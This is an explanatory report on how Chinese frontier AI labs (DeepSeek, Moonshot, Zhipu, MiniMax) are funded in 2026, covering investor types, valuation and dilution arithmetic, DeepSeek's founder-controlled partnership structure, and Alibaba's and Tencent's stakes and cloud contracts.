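# Funding sources of Chinese frontier AI labs

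## The labs, their investors and how investors gain influence

Chinese frontier AI labs (developers whose best models match or nearly match the strongest available) pay for most of their chips, electricity and staff with investors' money, because sales of their models cover only part of the cost. Until 2026 they raised that money privately. In January 2026 two of the labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong, and in June a third, DeepSeek, took outside investment for the first time. Founders, internet companies, state bodies, venture firms and stock-market investors now own parts of these companies. They want different things and need their money back at different times. These differences may affect two decisions that matter well beyond the companies: whether a lab publishes its models' weights (the learned parameters, which let anyone download and run the model), and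 how much it spends on safety, which includes tests for dangerous abilities, protection against misuse and research on keeping models under control.

### The main labs

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, belongs largely to its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer. It first raised money from outside investors in June 2026. A second round, its Series B, valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan (US$91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

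Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. Yang Zhilin founded the company in 2023 after doing AI research at Carnegie Mellon University. Its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the world's largest open-weight model, according to China Money Network.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and develops the GLM models. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 placed second in the world in one ranking of web-programming ability in June 2026, behind a model from the US lab Anthropic.

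MiniMax, in Shanghai, builds models for text, images and video. It released its latest flagship, M4, on 3 December 2026 and plans to publish the weights later. *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (伊万, 2026) reported that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said M4 "should be" the best model in China at present, but that the company scored it internally at only 50 points.

Other leading developers include StepFun, a Shanghai start-up; ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; and Alibaba's Qwen team. ByteDance and Alibaba can fund their models with profits from their other businesses, so their AI budgets depend less on outside investors.

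### Five types of investor

A founder usually wants control and the freedom to pursue a research goal, and has no deadline for getting the money back. The clearest case is Liang, who put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's June round of roughly 50 billion and told investors that the company was interested only in doing "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models, according to a source quoted in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

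Platform companies are large internet firms, such as Alibaba and Tencent, that sell cloud computing, build their own models and invest in other labs. A stake in a lab can bring them a cloud customer, a model to use in their apps, and some protection if their own researchers fall behind. They invest their own money and can hold shares for as long as they like. They may get part of their return early, when the lab pays them for computing.

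State capital covers government funds, state-owned companies and state-controlled financial firms. Its managers have to show progress on policy aims, such as making the domestic AI industry less dependent on foreign chips, and they answer for losses of public money. Their deadlines vary. A state telecom company such as China Mobile can own shares for decades, while a government guidance fund, which a central or local government sets up to invest in industries it favours, normally has a fixed life.

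Venture funds invest other people's money and have to return it, typically within about ten years. Moonshot's first investors, including Sequoia China (now HSG) and ZhenFund, invested in 2023 at a valuation of US$300 million, according to IT之家's *月之暗面Kimi将以投前500亿美元估值洽谈IPO前最后一轮融资* (2026). By October 2026 the company was valued at about US$50 billion. To turn that gain into cash, those funds need either a buyer for their shares or a stock-market listing. Chinese venture contracts also often set a deadline for listing and let investors demand their money back if the company misses it.

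Public shareholders, from pension funds to individuals, buy shares on the stock exchange. They want the share price to rise, or sometimes dividends. The company never has to repay them, so they get their money back by selling their shares to someone else, which they can do on any trading day.

Some of DeepSeek's new owners don't fit neatly into any of these types. Yicai Global lists the battery maker CATL, the carmaker Geely, the appliance maker Midea and the phone maker Vivo among the Series B investors or their backers. Like platform companies, they may be customers as well as owners, and few of them have a deadline to sell.

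### Valuation, dilution, votes and lock-ups

Suppose a company called Lantern has 10 million shares. Its founder owns 8 million and a venture fund owns 2 million. A new investor pays 250 million yuan for 2.5 million newly issued shares, or 100 yuan each. At that price the old shares are worth 1 billion yuan, which is the pre-money valuation. Adding the new cash gives a post-money valuation of 1.25 billion yuan. Lantern has received only 250 million yuan of this, and the other 1 billion is inferred from the price of the new shares.

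The investor now owns 20% of Lantern. The founder still has 8 million shares, but they are now 64% of the company instead of 80%, and the venture fund's stake has fallen from 20% to 16%. This fall in percentage is called dilution, and it is greater when the share price is lower. If the investor had paid only 50 yuan a share, Lantern would have had to issue 5 million shares to raise the same sum, and the founder would have ended up with 53%. In DeepSeek's Series B round, the investors' joint holding company ended up with 17.3% of DeepSeek, so an earlier owner that bought no more shares kept a little under 83% of its former percentage.

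A shareholder's voting power can differ from their ownership stake. Suppose later rounds bring Lantern's total to 40 million shares and leave the founder with 20%, or 8 million. With one vote per share, the other owners could outvote the founder. If each of the founder's shares carries ten votes, the founder has 80 million of 112 million votes, or 71%. Hong Kong's exchange adds "-W" to the stock names of companies with unequal voting rights, and MiniMax trades there as MINIMAX-W.

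When Lantern lists, its venture fund may have to agree to a lock-up, a promise not to sell its shares for six months. If 100,000 Lantern shares trade on a normal day, the fund's 2 million shares equal twenty days of trading, and other investors may sell before the lock-up ends to get ahead of the fund. Lock-ups at Zhipu and MiniMax began to end in July 2026, part of a wave of expiries that was about to free US$11.5 billion of shares for sale (Chan, 2026, *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*).

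The table shows where the four labs stood in December 2026. The Moonshot entry is based on 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

| Lab | Main investor types | Latest valuation or market value | Value reported by | Listing status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder; platform companies; state capital; venture funds; industrial companies | About US$91.7bn (615.5bn yuan), post-money, Series B round, as reported on 20 November 2026 | Yicai Global | Private |
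| Moonshot | Founder; platform companies; venture funds; state capital | About US$50bn, last private round, October 2026 | 凤凰网科技 | Private; aims to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Public shareholders; state capital, platform companies and venture funds from before the listing | About US$66bn, early September 2026 | China Money Network | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
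| MiniMax | Public shareholders; founder; platform companies and venture funds from before the listing | About HK$61.8bn (roughly US$7.9bn), 7 December 2026 | 伊万 | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |

These figures can't be used to rank the labs because they were set in different ways and at different times. The values of DeepSeek and Moonshot come from prices negotiated by a limited group of investors, and they stay fixed until the next funding round. Market values change daily. Jiang put MiniMax at US$17.7 billion in mid-June, more than twice its value in December, and Zhipu's September figure may be just as out of date.

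### Six channels of influence

To influence a lab, an investor needs more than a stake in it. Six means of influence are plausible: votes, board seats, the threat to sell, control of the next funding round, commercial contracts, and access to permits or public resources. Each leads to different expectations about model releases and safety spending. More than one can affect the same decision, so the useful evidence is mostly what changed after an investor arrived and whether labs with different owners behave differently.

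Shareholders vote on a company's charter, on large issues of new shares and on who sits on the board. They rarely vote on whether to publish a model, so votes matter mainly because they decide who runs the company. A very large investment may buy few votes. Tencent supplied about 9.6% of the money in DeepSeek's Series B round and got roughly 1.7% of the company for it, on top of what it bought in June. If investors gain influence mainly through votes, releases and safety budgets should depend on what the majority holder believes, and new minority investors should not change them. Comparing DeepSeek before and after June 2026 is the obvious way to test this.

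A board seat gives an investor early information, which a small block of votes does not. A director sees budgets and release plans before outsiders do, can ask for reports, and has a say in hiring or dismissing the chief executive. A new director's influence should show within months in matters that boards approve, such as the annual budget, the licence on a flagship model or a risk policy. A director from a company with a competing model might argue for delaying a free release. On safety, this influence is more likely to lead to a written risk policy than a bigger research team, because boards work through documents.

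The investors who can threaten to sell are mostly public shareholders and early investors whose lock-ups have ended. Selling can lower the share price, which makes staff share awards worth less and, as at Lantern, forces the company to give up a larger stake for the same cash. MiniMax faced this problem in July 2026. *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company set out to raise HK$16 billion through new shares and convertible bonds (loans that the lender may exchange for shares) while its share price was falling and a lock-up expiry was adding sellers. If this pressure is strong, we would expect listed labs to time releases to lift the price before they issue shares or lock-ups end. We would also expect them to favour visible gains in ability over safety work that brings in no revenue, at least until an accident hurts the share price. Investors do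 react to releases, and *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that MiniMax's shares rose by more than 40% at one point on the day after M4 came out. That reaction gives managers a motive to time releases, but it isn't evidence that they chose M4's date with the share price in mind.

A private lab that spends faster than it earns depends on whoever will fund it next. Investors have the most leverage just before they sign, but they lose it when too many others want to invest. Moonshot has been in a stronger position than its investors. *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (李, 2026) reports that Yang told staff in a letter at the end of 2025 that the company could raise more from private investors than from a stock-market listing, so it was in no hurry to list. In July 2026 it raised US$3.5 billion after seeking between US$1 billion and US$2 billion, according to 腾讯财经's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值*.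 By September it had nonetheless filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. If this account of investor leverage is right, we would expect major releases to cluster shortly before funding rounds, and labs to keep publishing weights while investors reward fast user growth. When money becomes scarce, we would expect labs to hold back their best models or charge more for them. We would expect safety spending to rise only if prospective investors ask about it before they commit.

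A company can gain influence over a lab through commercial contracts, whether or not it owns shares. A cloud company may offer cheap computing, a chipmaker may help a lab's engineers, and a large customer may insist on certain features. MiniMax tuned M4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips and on chips from Alibaba's T-Head unit, although 每日经济新闻 notes that MiniMax did not train the model on Chinese chips. Moonshot has discussed sharing revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in return for their hosting Kimi, and China Money Network names none of the three among Moonshot's investors. Labs influenced mainly by contracts would probably release models early on a partner's cloud or chips, and their open-weight licences would probably reserve the right to charge companies that host the models commercially. They would probably direct safety spending to what business customers inspect, such as data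 security and reliability, and spend less on risks to people outside the contract.

The last channel is access to permits and public resources, which the state can use to press labs even if it owns no shares in them. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public needs regulatory approval, and a Hong Kong listing requires clearance from the mainland's securities regulator. Local governments can also help with land, electricity and subsidised computing. Moonshot had to move its legal home from an offshore company to one in mainland China to meet the regulators' conditions for its listing, according to China Money Network. If permits matter rather than ownership, labs should behave much alike whoever owns them. All should put safety money into the content controls and security checks that regulators examine, and all should keep releasing open weights for as long as officials approve.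 Labs with more state capital should differ from the rest if state ownership has an effect of its own, for instance by supporting Chinese chips sooner or by accepting closer official review before a release.

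## How DeepSeek moved from hedge-fund money to outside investors

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, supplied all of DeepSeek's funding from its own balance sheet from 2023 until June 2026, as Dina reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). Liang then raised about 156.5 billion yuan in two rounds that closed within five months of each other. About 20 billion yuan of that was his own money. Outside investors supplied the rest and received almost no voting rights.

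### Chips that High-Flyer had already bought

A hedge fund invests its clients' money and charges them an annual management fee, which is a small percentage of their assets, and a performance fee, which is a share of any profit it makes for them. It can also trade with its own capital. High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades, so it was buying AI chips years before Liang started an AI lab. Liang told the Chinese business outlet 暗涌Waves, in *疯狂的幻方* (2023), that the fund had gone from a single graphics chip to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and about 10,000 in 2021.

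DeepSeek began with a computing cluster that the hedge fund High-Flyer had already paid for. High-Flyer's first large cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, cost nearly 200 million yuan and had about 1,100 chips. Fire-Flyer 2 cost about 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), An, Bi, Chen and colleagues explained that the engineers kept the price down by buying the cheaper version of the A100, which plugs into an ordinary server, and writing their own software to make up for its slower links between chips. They reported performance close to that of Nvidia's own machines at about half the cost and with 40% less energy.

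Liang had nonetheless talked to venture firms. In the 2023 interview, he said many were wary of funding research because they needed to cash out and wanted products on sale quickly. A year later, in *揭秘DeepSeek* (2024), he told the same outlet that he had no plans to raise money soon. He said DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

### Why it needed more in 2026

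By 2026, US export controls and a worldwide shortage of memory chips had made Nvidia's best processors very expensive in China. During the four months of DeepSeek's second round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays reporting by the US outlet The Information. The 105.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in that round would buy about 7,000 of these servers at the lower price and about 5,550 at the higher one, a difference of nearly 12,000 chips.

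DeepSeek also spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, up from 1.2 billion in all of 2025, as 张 (2026) reported in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. The money went on renting servers and buying chips and other equipment. Revenue in the same seven months was about 475 million yuan, roughly ten times the figure for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. Infrastructure spending was therefore about 23 times revenue.

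The net loss for the period was only 715 million yuan, despite 11 billion of spending. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warns against subtracting the spending from revenue to calculate a loss. Companies normally spread the cost of servers over several years in their accounts but have to pay the supplier up front, so the loss understates how much cash DeepSeek needed. 张 reports that 82.9% of the revenue from selling access to its models was left after the direct costs of providing it. DeepSeek was spending the cash on capacity for larger models and more users.

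DeepSeek was spending nearly 1.6 billion yuan a month on infrastructure, more than an ordinary hedge fund could sustain. Suppose a fund manages 70 billion yuan, charges 1% a year and keeps 20% of profits. In a year when its trades return 20%, it earns 700 million yuan in management fees and 2.8 billion in performance fees, before paying staff and taxes. That would cover a little over two months of DeepSeek's infrastructure spending. In a year without profits, the fund would earn only the management fees, which would cover less than two weeks.

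Sales were growing quickly but from a low base. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* puts annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at US$1 billion by October, double that of about three months earlier. That is roughly 6.7 billion yuan, or about a third of a year of DeepSeek's infrastructure spending at its January–July rate.

DeepSeek also had a staffing reason to raise outside money. Competitors with a listed share price or a recent funding round could offer engineers shares with a known value, while DeepSeek's shares had no price set by outside investors. The headline of an April 2026 commentary in the technology newspaper Digitimes linked the change in its funding strategy to a "talent drain". After the June round, DeepSeek's first big move was to recruit people to work on coding agents, search, computing infrastructure and industry data, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股*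 (2026). DeepSeek has not published its wage bill, so how much staff mattered relative to chips is a guess, but the infrastructure figures alone are enough to explain why it sought outside money.

### The June round

DeepSeek began the round in April 2026 and closed it in June with about 51 billion yuan, which many reports round to 50 billion. Liang put in 20 billion, Tencent about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates about 5 billion. The rest came from the internet companies NetEase and JD.com, several venture firms and a national AI fund, which contributed about 980 million, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026).

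Liang made preparations before DeepSeek took outside money. 钛媒体 reports that he raised his direct stake from 1% to 34% before the round and held 100% of the votes. In mid-May, a new limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, appeared in the company registry. Limited partners supply the money and share the profits, while a general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote any shares the partnership owns. Chengli's general partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a company 99% owned by Liang.

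The investors paid into the partnership, which took an 8.52% stake in DeepSeek. Tencent owns about a third of the partnership, giving it a claim on about 2.8% of DeepSeek's value at that point, but Chengce casts the partnership's votes. 智东西 adds that investors promised to hold their stakes for five years unless DeepSeek lists sooner. That is a long time for a venture fund with a ten-year life to keep money in one company.

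Only the national AI fund, part of the central government's system of investment funds, stayed outside this arrangement. It bought 0.28% of DeepSeek directly, so it presumably kept its voting rights. That stake is too small to win a shareholder vote on its own, but a direct shareholder has some legal rights to company information that a limited partner may lack.

Liang's own 20 billion yuan is harder to trace. The registry shows that DeepSeek's registered capital (its nominal share capital) rose in July from 15 million to about 16.45 million yuan, and the stakes of the partnership and the national fund account for the whole increase. The outside investors listed by 东方财富网 hold more than 99% of the partnership, which leaves almost nothing for Liang as a limited partner. Dina called his contribution a controlling share of the raise, yet it bought him no new shares in July. He most likely paid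 in earlier, when his direct stake rose to 34%.

Reports of the June valuation differ by as much as 80 billion yuan. A source told Jiang that DeepSeek was worth about 400 billion after the round, while 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, puts it at around 330 billion. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) calculated 320 to 350 billion from the stakes that two small indirect investors, a bag maker and a vitamin maker, disclosed to the stock exchange. The registry supports the top of that range. The outsiders paid about 31 billion yuan (51 billion minus Liang's 20 billion) for 8.8% of the company, which implies a value of about 352 billion.

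### The October round

DeepSeek started raising money again in mid-July. In September it was aiming for 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 500 billion, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). It raised about 105.5 billion, partly because of demand and chip prices. The Information also reported that DeepSeek wanted a reserve in case an AI bubble burst, after seeing MiniMax and Zhipu shares fall when their early investors became free to sell.

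In a structure nearly the same as June's, a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, took in 31 investors and acquired 17.265% of DeepSeek, again with Chengce as general partner. Before the investors joined, Chengce held 83.33% of the partnership, or 5,000 of its 6,000 yuan in registered contributions. That 5,000 yuan is now only 0.0001% of the partnership, but Chengce still makes the decisions, so on paper it controls the votes that go with more than 100 billion yuan of other people's money.

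郑 reports that the October investors have no voting rights either. It is less clear whether they also accepted a five-year lock-up, because press accounts describe one only for the June round and DeepSeek has not published the October round's terms or size.

The national AI fund was probably an exception again, buying its stake directly rather than through the partnership. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan in the round, and the partnership took 3,438,974 of that. The remaining 32,237 yuan is about 0.16% of the company, worth just under 1 billion yuan at the October price. 智东西 reports that the fund also invested about 1 billion yuan in this round, and the fund isn't among the 31 partners. No report has confirmed a second direct purchase.

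DeepSeek was selective about its investors. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) describes the process from the investors' side. Venture funds had to name their own backers, and DeepSeek rejected at least one backer that several funds had been competing to sign up. It told some industrial companies to invest through a fund instead of joining the partnership themselves. Investors who asked for better terms were almost always told there was nothing to negotiate, and they got little information about the company. Investors from June had priority for the new shares.

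One state investor stayed out because its own rules didn't allow it to invest through such a structure. Evidently, not every state investor could get the same treatment as the national AI fund. Some financial investors also held back after calculating how much taxes and other costs would reduce their returns.

The registry lists each partner's percentage but not the amount paid. Tencent paid about 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of the partnership, so the other contributions can be calculated by proportion. CATL's three funds put in 10 billion between them, China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities 8 billion each, the venture firm Monolith 7.5 billion, and a fund with links to the state insurer China Life 5 billion. The Monolith figure matches what The Information reported separately.

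Press reports are unclear about each investor type's share of the funding. 钛媒体 breaks down the October round as 27% state investors, 26.5% venture capital and 41.9% technology companies, which adds up to only 95.4%. The state investors' 27% is for October, up from 2% in June. The other two figures appear to be shares of both rounds combined, because 智东西 gives technology companies about 42% and state investors about 19% of the two-round total. With 26.5% for venture capital and 13% for Liang's 20 billion, the combined shares add up to about 100%.

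Among the October partners, internet and industrial companies supplied about 37% of the round, venture and private equity firms about 36%, and state investors about 27%. These shares come from classifying each partner individually, with the telecom companies and a fund linked to the state-owned chipmaker SMIC counted as state investors.

These groups are less separate than they look, because a good deal of the venture funds' money comes from companies. 杨 found 13 listed companies with money in Monolith's fund, including the video site Bilibili, the bubble-tea chain Mixue and the gold and copper producer Zijin Mining. None of the 13 appears on DeepSeek's own shareholder list.

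### How much of DeepSeek outsiders own

DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in October at a reported post-money valuation of 615.5 billion, which implies that the new shares made up 17.1% of the company. The registry puts them at 17.4%, which implies a valuation of about 605 billion. That matches the 500 billion valuation DeepSeek had sought in September plus the new money. No one has published an explanation for the extra 10 billion in the press figure, which makes little difference to anyone's stake.

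The new shares diluted Tencent's June stake from about 2.8% to about 2.3%. Tencent bought about 1.7% more in October, bringing its stake in DeepSeek to about 4%, for which it paid a total of 20 billion yuan.

The table applies the same dilution to everyone. Liang's figure is an estimate from IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), and the others come from the registry figures.

| Owner | Approximate share of DeepSeek after October | Who casts the votes |
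|---|---|---|
| Liang, directly and through other entities | 67.4% | Liang |
| October partnership | 17.3% | Liang, through Chengce |
| June partnership | 7.0% | Liang, through Chengce |
| National AI fund | 0.4% | The fund, presumably |
| Other owners from before June | 7.9% | Not public |

Outsiders therefore own about 24.7% of DeepSeek. This estimate assumes that all the shares issued since June went to outside investors, that no outsider owned any before then, and that nobody has since sold. It also treats the small October remainder as the national AI fund's, but if somebody else bought those shares, the outsiders' total would change by less than 0.2 percentage points. The owners from before June may be Liang's colleagues or staff, but if some are outside investors, outsiders could own as much as 32.6%.

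Liang would keep control even without the partnerships. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for the biggest decisions, such as changing the charter or issuing new capital, and his 67.4% is just above that. Counting the partnerships, he controls at least 91.7%.

### The case for founder control and the case against

Liang avoided venture capital in 2023 because he thought investors would push for products before the research was ready. The 2026 terms address that concern. Investors can't vote down a long research project or replace the chief executive, and under the June terms they can't sell for five years unless the company lists. Liang also told them before they invested that his goal was artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities, so they can hardly complain later that he misled them about his priorities.

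The size of the two rounds also protects him, because a lab with that much cash doesn't have to please its next investor. At the spending rate of early 2026, 156.5 billion yuan would pay for more than eight years of infrastructure. That rate will surely rise, but even if it tripled, the money would last nearly three years.

DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, and in September it hired a chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, from the investment firm Hillhouse. Liang used to say that he was in no hurry to list the company, but 郑 reports that it is now preparing to do so in Shanghai. No outsider could have forced any of these steps. The cost of research seems to have pushed DeepSeek towards ordinary business habits while Liang stayed fully in charge, so founder control protects research from impatient shareholders better than from chip prices.

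The stronger objection is that no shareholder could overrule Liang if he spent most of the money on a line of research that failed, or released a model that his own staff thought was dangerous. Outside investors received little information when they invested, so they might not find out in time. Those who trust his judgment today could not hold him to it if he changed his mind by 2029, and if he fell ill or left, the votes would pass to whoever took over his companies. Partnership agreements often let the limited partners remove a general partner for serious misconduct, but the agreements for these two partnerships are not public.

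Defenders of the arrangement can fairly argue that more outside votes wouldn't automatically bring more caution. Tencent builds competing models, venture funds want a profitable sale, and state investors serve industrial policy, so any of them might overrule Liang for reasons unrelated to good research or safety. That is a good reason not to give these investors control, but it doesn't justify having no independent check at all. Liang could have offered to appoint directors he can't dismiss, or to allow an outside review before major releases, without giving up his majority. Investors who were competing to get in had little power to ask for either.

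## What Alibaba and Tencent own and what they get for it

Tencent paid about 20 billion yuan for 4% of DeepSeek and got no voting rights. It has also invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, as has its competitor Alibaba. Alibaba's stake in Moonshot is by far the largest of these stakes. Its stake in MiniMax comes with a board seat and a fast-growing cloud contract. MiniMax has to publish what it pays under that contract because it is a listed company.

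### MiniMax and Zhipu

Alibaba owned 13.7% of MiniMax and Tencent owned 2.6% just before the company listed in Hong Kong, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*. Caixin Global (2026) reported that their stakes were 12.52% and 2.37% when trading began on 9 January 2026. Alibaba had also bought shares in the listing as one of 14 cornerstone investors named by TechNode (2026). Cornerstone investors get a guaranteed allotment of shares in return for promising not to sell for a set period.

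By 21 August Alibaba's stake was 11.36%, according to MiniMax's shareholder circular *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). MiniMax had issued 35.6 million new shares in July, which alone would have diluted a 12.52% stake to about 11.2%, so the lower figure doesn't indicate that Alibaba sold shares.

Neither company has many votes in MiniMax, because the founders' shares carry ten votes each on most questions. The website taibo.cn put Alibaba's share of the votes at 3.69% and Tencent's at 0.7% at the time of the listing. MiniMax applies the term "controlling shareholders" only to its founder, Yan Junjie, and a group of holding companies, although Yicai Global used it for Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba has more say on the board, where Chen Yingjie, managing director of its strategic investment department, is one of nine directors.

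Alibaba and Tencent also back Zhipu, according to China Daily (2026), which gives no percentages. Their direct stakes are probably below 3.5%, because neither is among the eight largest owners listed by the data site Simply Wall St in *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited* (Zhipu's legal name). The list includes Ant Group, a payments company about one-third owned by Alibaba, with 3.61%, and the food-delivery company Meituan, with 3.86%.

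### Moonshot's funding rounds

In the year to March 2024, Alibaba spent about US$0.8 billion on roughly 36% of Moonshot, according to Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report*. That price implies the whole company was worth about US$2.2 billion. Alibaba bought preferred stock, which normally entitles its owner to be repaid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closed.

Moonshot's value rose slowly at first, to US$4.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026). Sales then grew quickly, with annualised revenue passing US$100 million in early March 2026 and US$200 million in April.

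China Money Network reported that Moonshot raised more than US$2 billion in May from investors including Meituan, China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE. The round valued Moonshot at US$20 billion, according to the deal's financial adviser, HF Capital, which later deleted the details from a social media post (Jiang, *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies*, 2026).

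The next round closed in July, soon after the launch of Kimi K3, and raised US$3.5 billion at a valuation of US$35 billion, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. Other reports gave lower valuations. A source told Jiang it was US$30 billion, for *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (2026). Dina's *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (2026) gave US$31.5 billion a few days before the round closed. The difference between US$31.5 billion and US$35 billion is exactly the amount raised, so the higher figure probably includes the new money.

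Moonshot immediately began seeking a last private funding round at a valuation of US$50 billion, not counting the new money. It had not disclosed how much it wanted to raise when the round opened, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). The round closed in October.

### How much of Moonshot Alibaba still owns

Moonshot's current shareholder list isn't public, because the company filed for its listing confidentially, as The Information reported in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. The stake can be estimated from the funding rounds. Suppose that Alibaba has neither bought nor sold since March 2024 and that all the money raised went into new shares. The May investors paid US$2 billion for a share of a company worth US$20 billion, or 10%. The July investors paid US$3.5 billion out of US$35 billion, also 10%. Each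 round left Alibaba with nine-tenths of its previous percentage:

36% × 0.9 × 0.9 = 29.2%

This figure is too high because it leaves out other share issues. Moonshot's round that closed in July was its third in about six months (Dina, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, 2026), so at least one earlier round is missing. Moonshot may also have raised money in 2024 and 2025 or issued shares to staff. If those issues diluted Alibaba by another 20%, its stake after July was about 23%. The October round would have reduced it slightly more. If Moonshot raised US$2.5 billion in that round, Alibaba now owns between 22% and 28%.

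The weakest assumption is that Alibaba bought no more shares. To keep a 36% stake through the May and July rounds, it would have had to supply 36% of the money raised, or about US$2 billion, which it could easily afford.

Alibaba paid US$0.8 billion for a stake that was worth US$12–15 billion at the price of the October round, assuming it held 23% to 29% just before that round. But it may have lost the power to block some decisions when its stake fell from 36%, because an owner needs more than a third of the votes to block a decision that requires two-thirds. If its shares carried ordinary votes, Alibaba would have had that power in 2024, but at 28% it would need other shareholders to vote with it.

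| Lab | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | About 36% in the year to March 2024; 22–28% after October 2026 (estimate) | Investor; China Money Network gives no percentage |
| MiniMax | 12.52% in January 2026; 11.36% in August 2026 | 2.37% in January 2026; about 2.1% after July (estimate, if it didn't trade) |
| Zhipu | Investor; China Daily gives no percentage. Ant Group owns 3.61% | Investor; China Daily gives no percentage |

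### How an investor can pay in cloud credits

A cloud company can pay for part of its stake in a lab with computing credits, which the lab spends on the company's servers. Suppose a cloud company buys 20% of Lantern, the invented lab from the first section, for 250 million yuan, paying 150 million in cash and 100 million in credits that expire after two years.

Lantern issues the full 20% at once. It can spend the cash on anything, but it can use the credits only for computing from this supplier. As Lantern uses the credits to train its models, the cloud company records up to 100 million yuan of revenue but receives no new cash, because Lantern has already paid for the computing with its shares.

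The credits may cost the investor much less than their face value of 100 million yuan. If the servers would otherwise have been idle and running them costs 60 million, the investor has given up 210 million in total for a stake priced at 250 million. If it had to turn away paying customers to make room for Lantern, the credits cost it the full 100 million.

Lantern's announced valuation of 1.25 billion yuan may also be too high. If another supplier would have sold the same computing for 80 million yuan, Lantern received 230 million yuan of value for a fifth of the company, which implies a valuation of 1.15 billion. During a chip shortage, the announced valuation can instead be too low, because a guaranteed place on a large cluster may be worth more to a lab than its price in cash if the lab can't find one elsewhere.

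After two years the credits run out. By then Lantern's data is on the investor's servers and its engineers have written their software for the investor's systems. Moving would take months, so Lantern probably stays and starts paying cash. The investor can then raise prices or give its own researchers priority when chips are scarce. Lantern can limit this risk by keeping some of its work on a second cloud, although that means paying engineers to support two systems.

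### What MiniMax pays Alibaba

An investor can get money back from a lab even without credits, because the lab can spend ordinary cash on the investor's cloud, as MiniMax's circular shows. Hong Kong's rules require a company to disclose regular business with a large shareholder and set a yearly ceiling on it. In August 2026, MiniMax proposed much higher ceilings for both its purchases from Alibaba Cloud and its sales to it.

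| Period | MiniMax to Alibaba Cloud, for computing (US$) | Alibaba to MiniMax, for use of its models (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.1 million | 0.04 million |
| 2024 | 10.0 million | 0.03 million |
| 2025 | 75.9 million | 0.34 million |
| First half of 2026 | 75.6 million | 0.50 million |
| Proposed ceiling, 2026 | 300 million (was 115 million) | 7.5 million (was 0.65 million) |
| Proposed ceiling, 2027 | 400 million (was 125 million) | 22 million (was 1 million) |
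| Proposed ceiling, 2028 | 500 million (was 135 million) | 33 million (was 1.5 million) |

In the first half of 2026, MiniMax paid Alibaba about 150 times what Alibaba paid MiniMax. MiniMax's cloud bill for those six months was nearly as large as its bill for all of 2025, when Alibaba Cloud's charges were equivalent to 30% of MiniMax's research and development expenses.

Much of the money for this comes from other shareholders. MiniMax plans to spend about US$1.62 billion, or 80% of the net proceeds of its July share and bond sales, on AI infrastructure and research by the end of 2027. If it spent up to its ceilings for the second half of 2026 and for 2027, it would pay Alibaba Cloud about US$624 million, nearly 40% of that sum. The ceilings aren't commitments, though, and MiniMax may spend much less.

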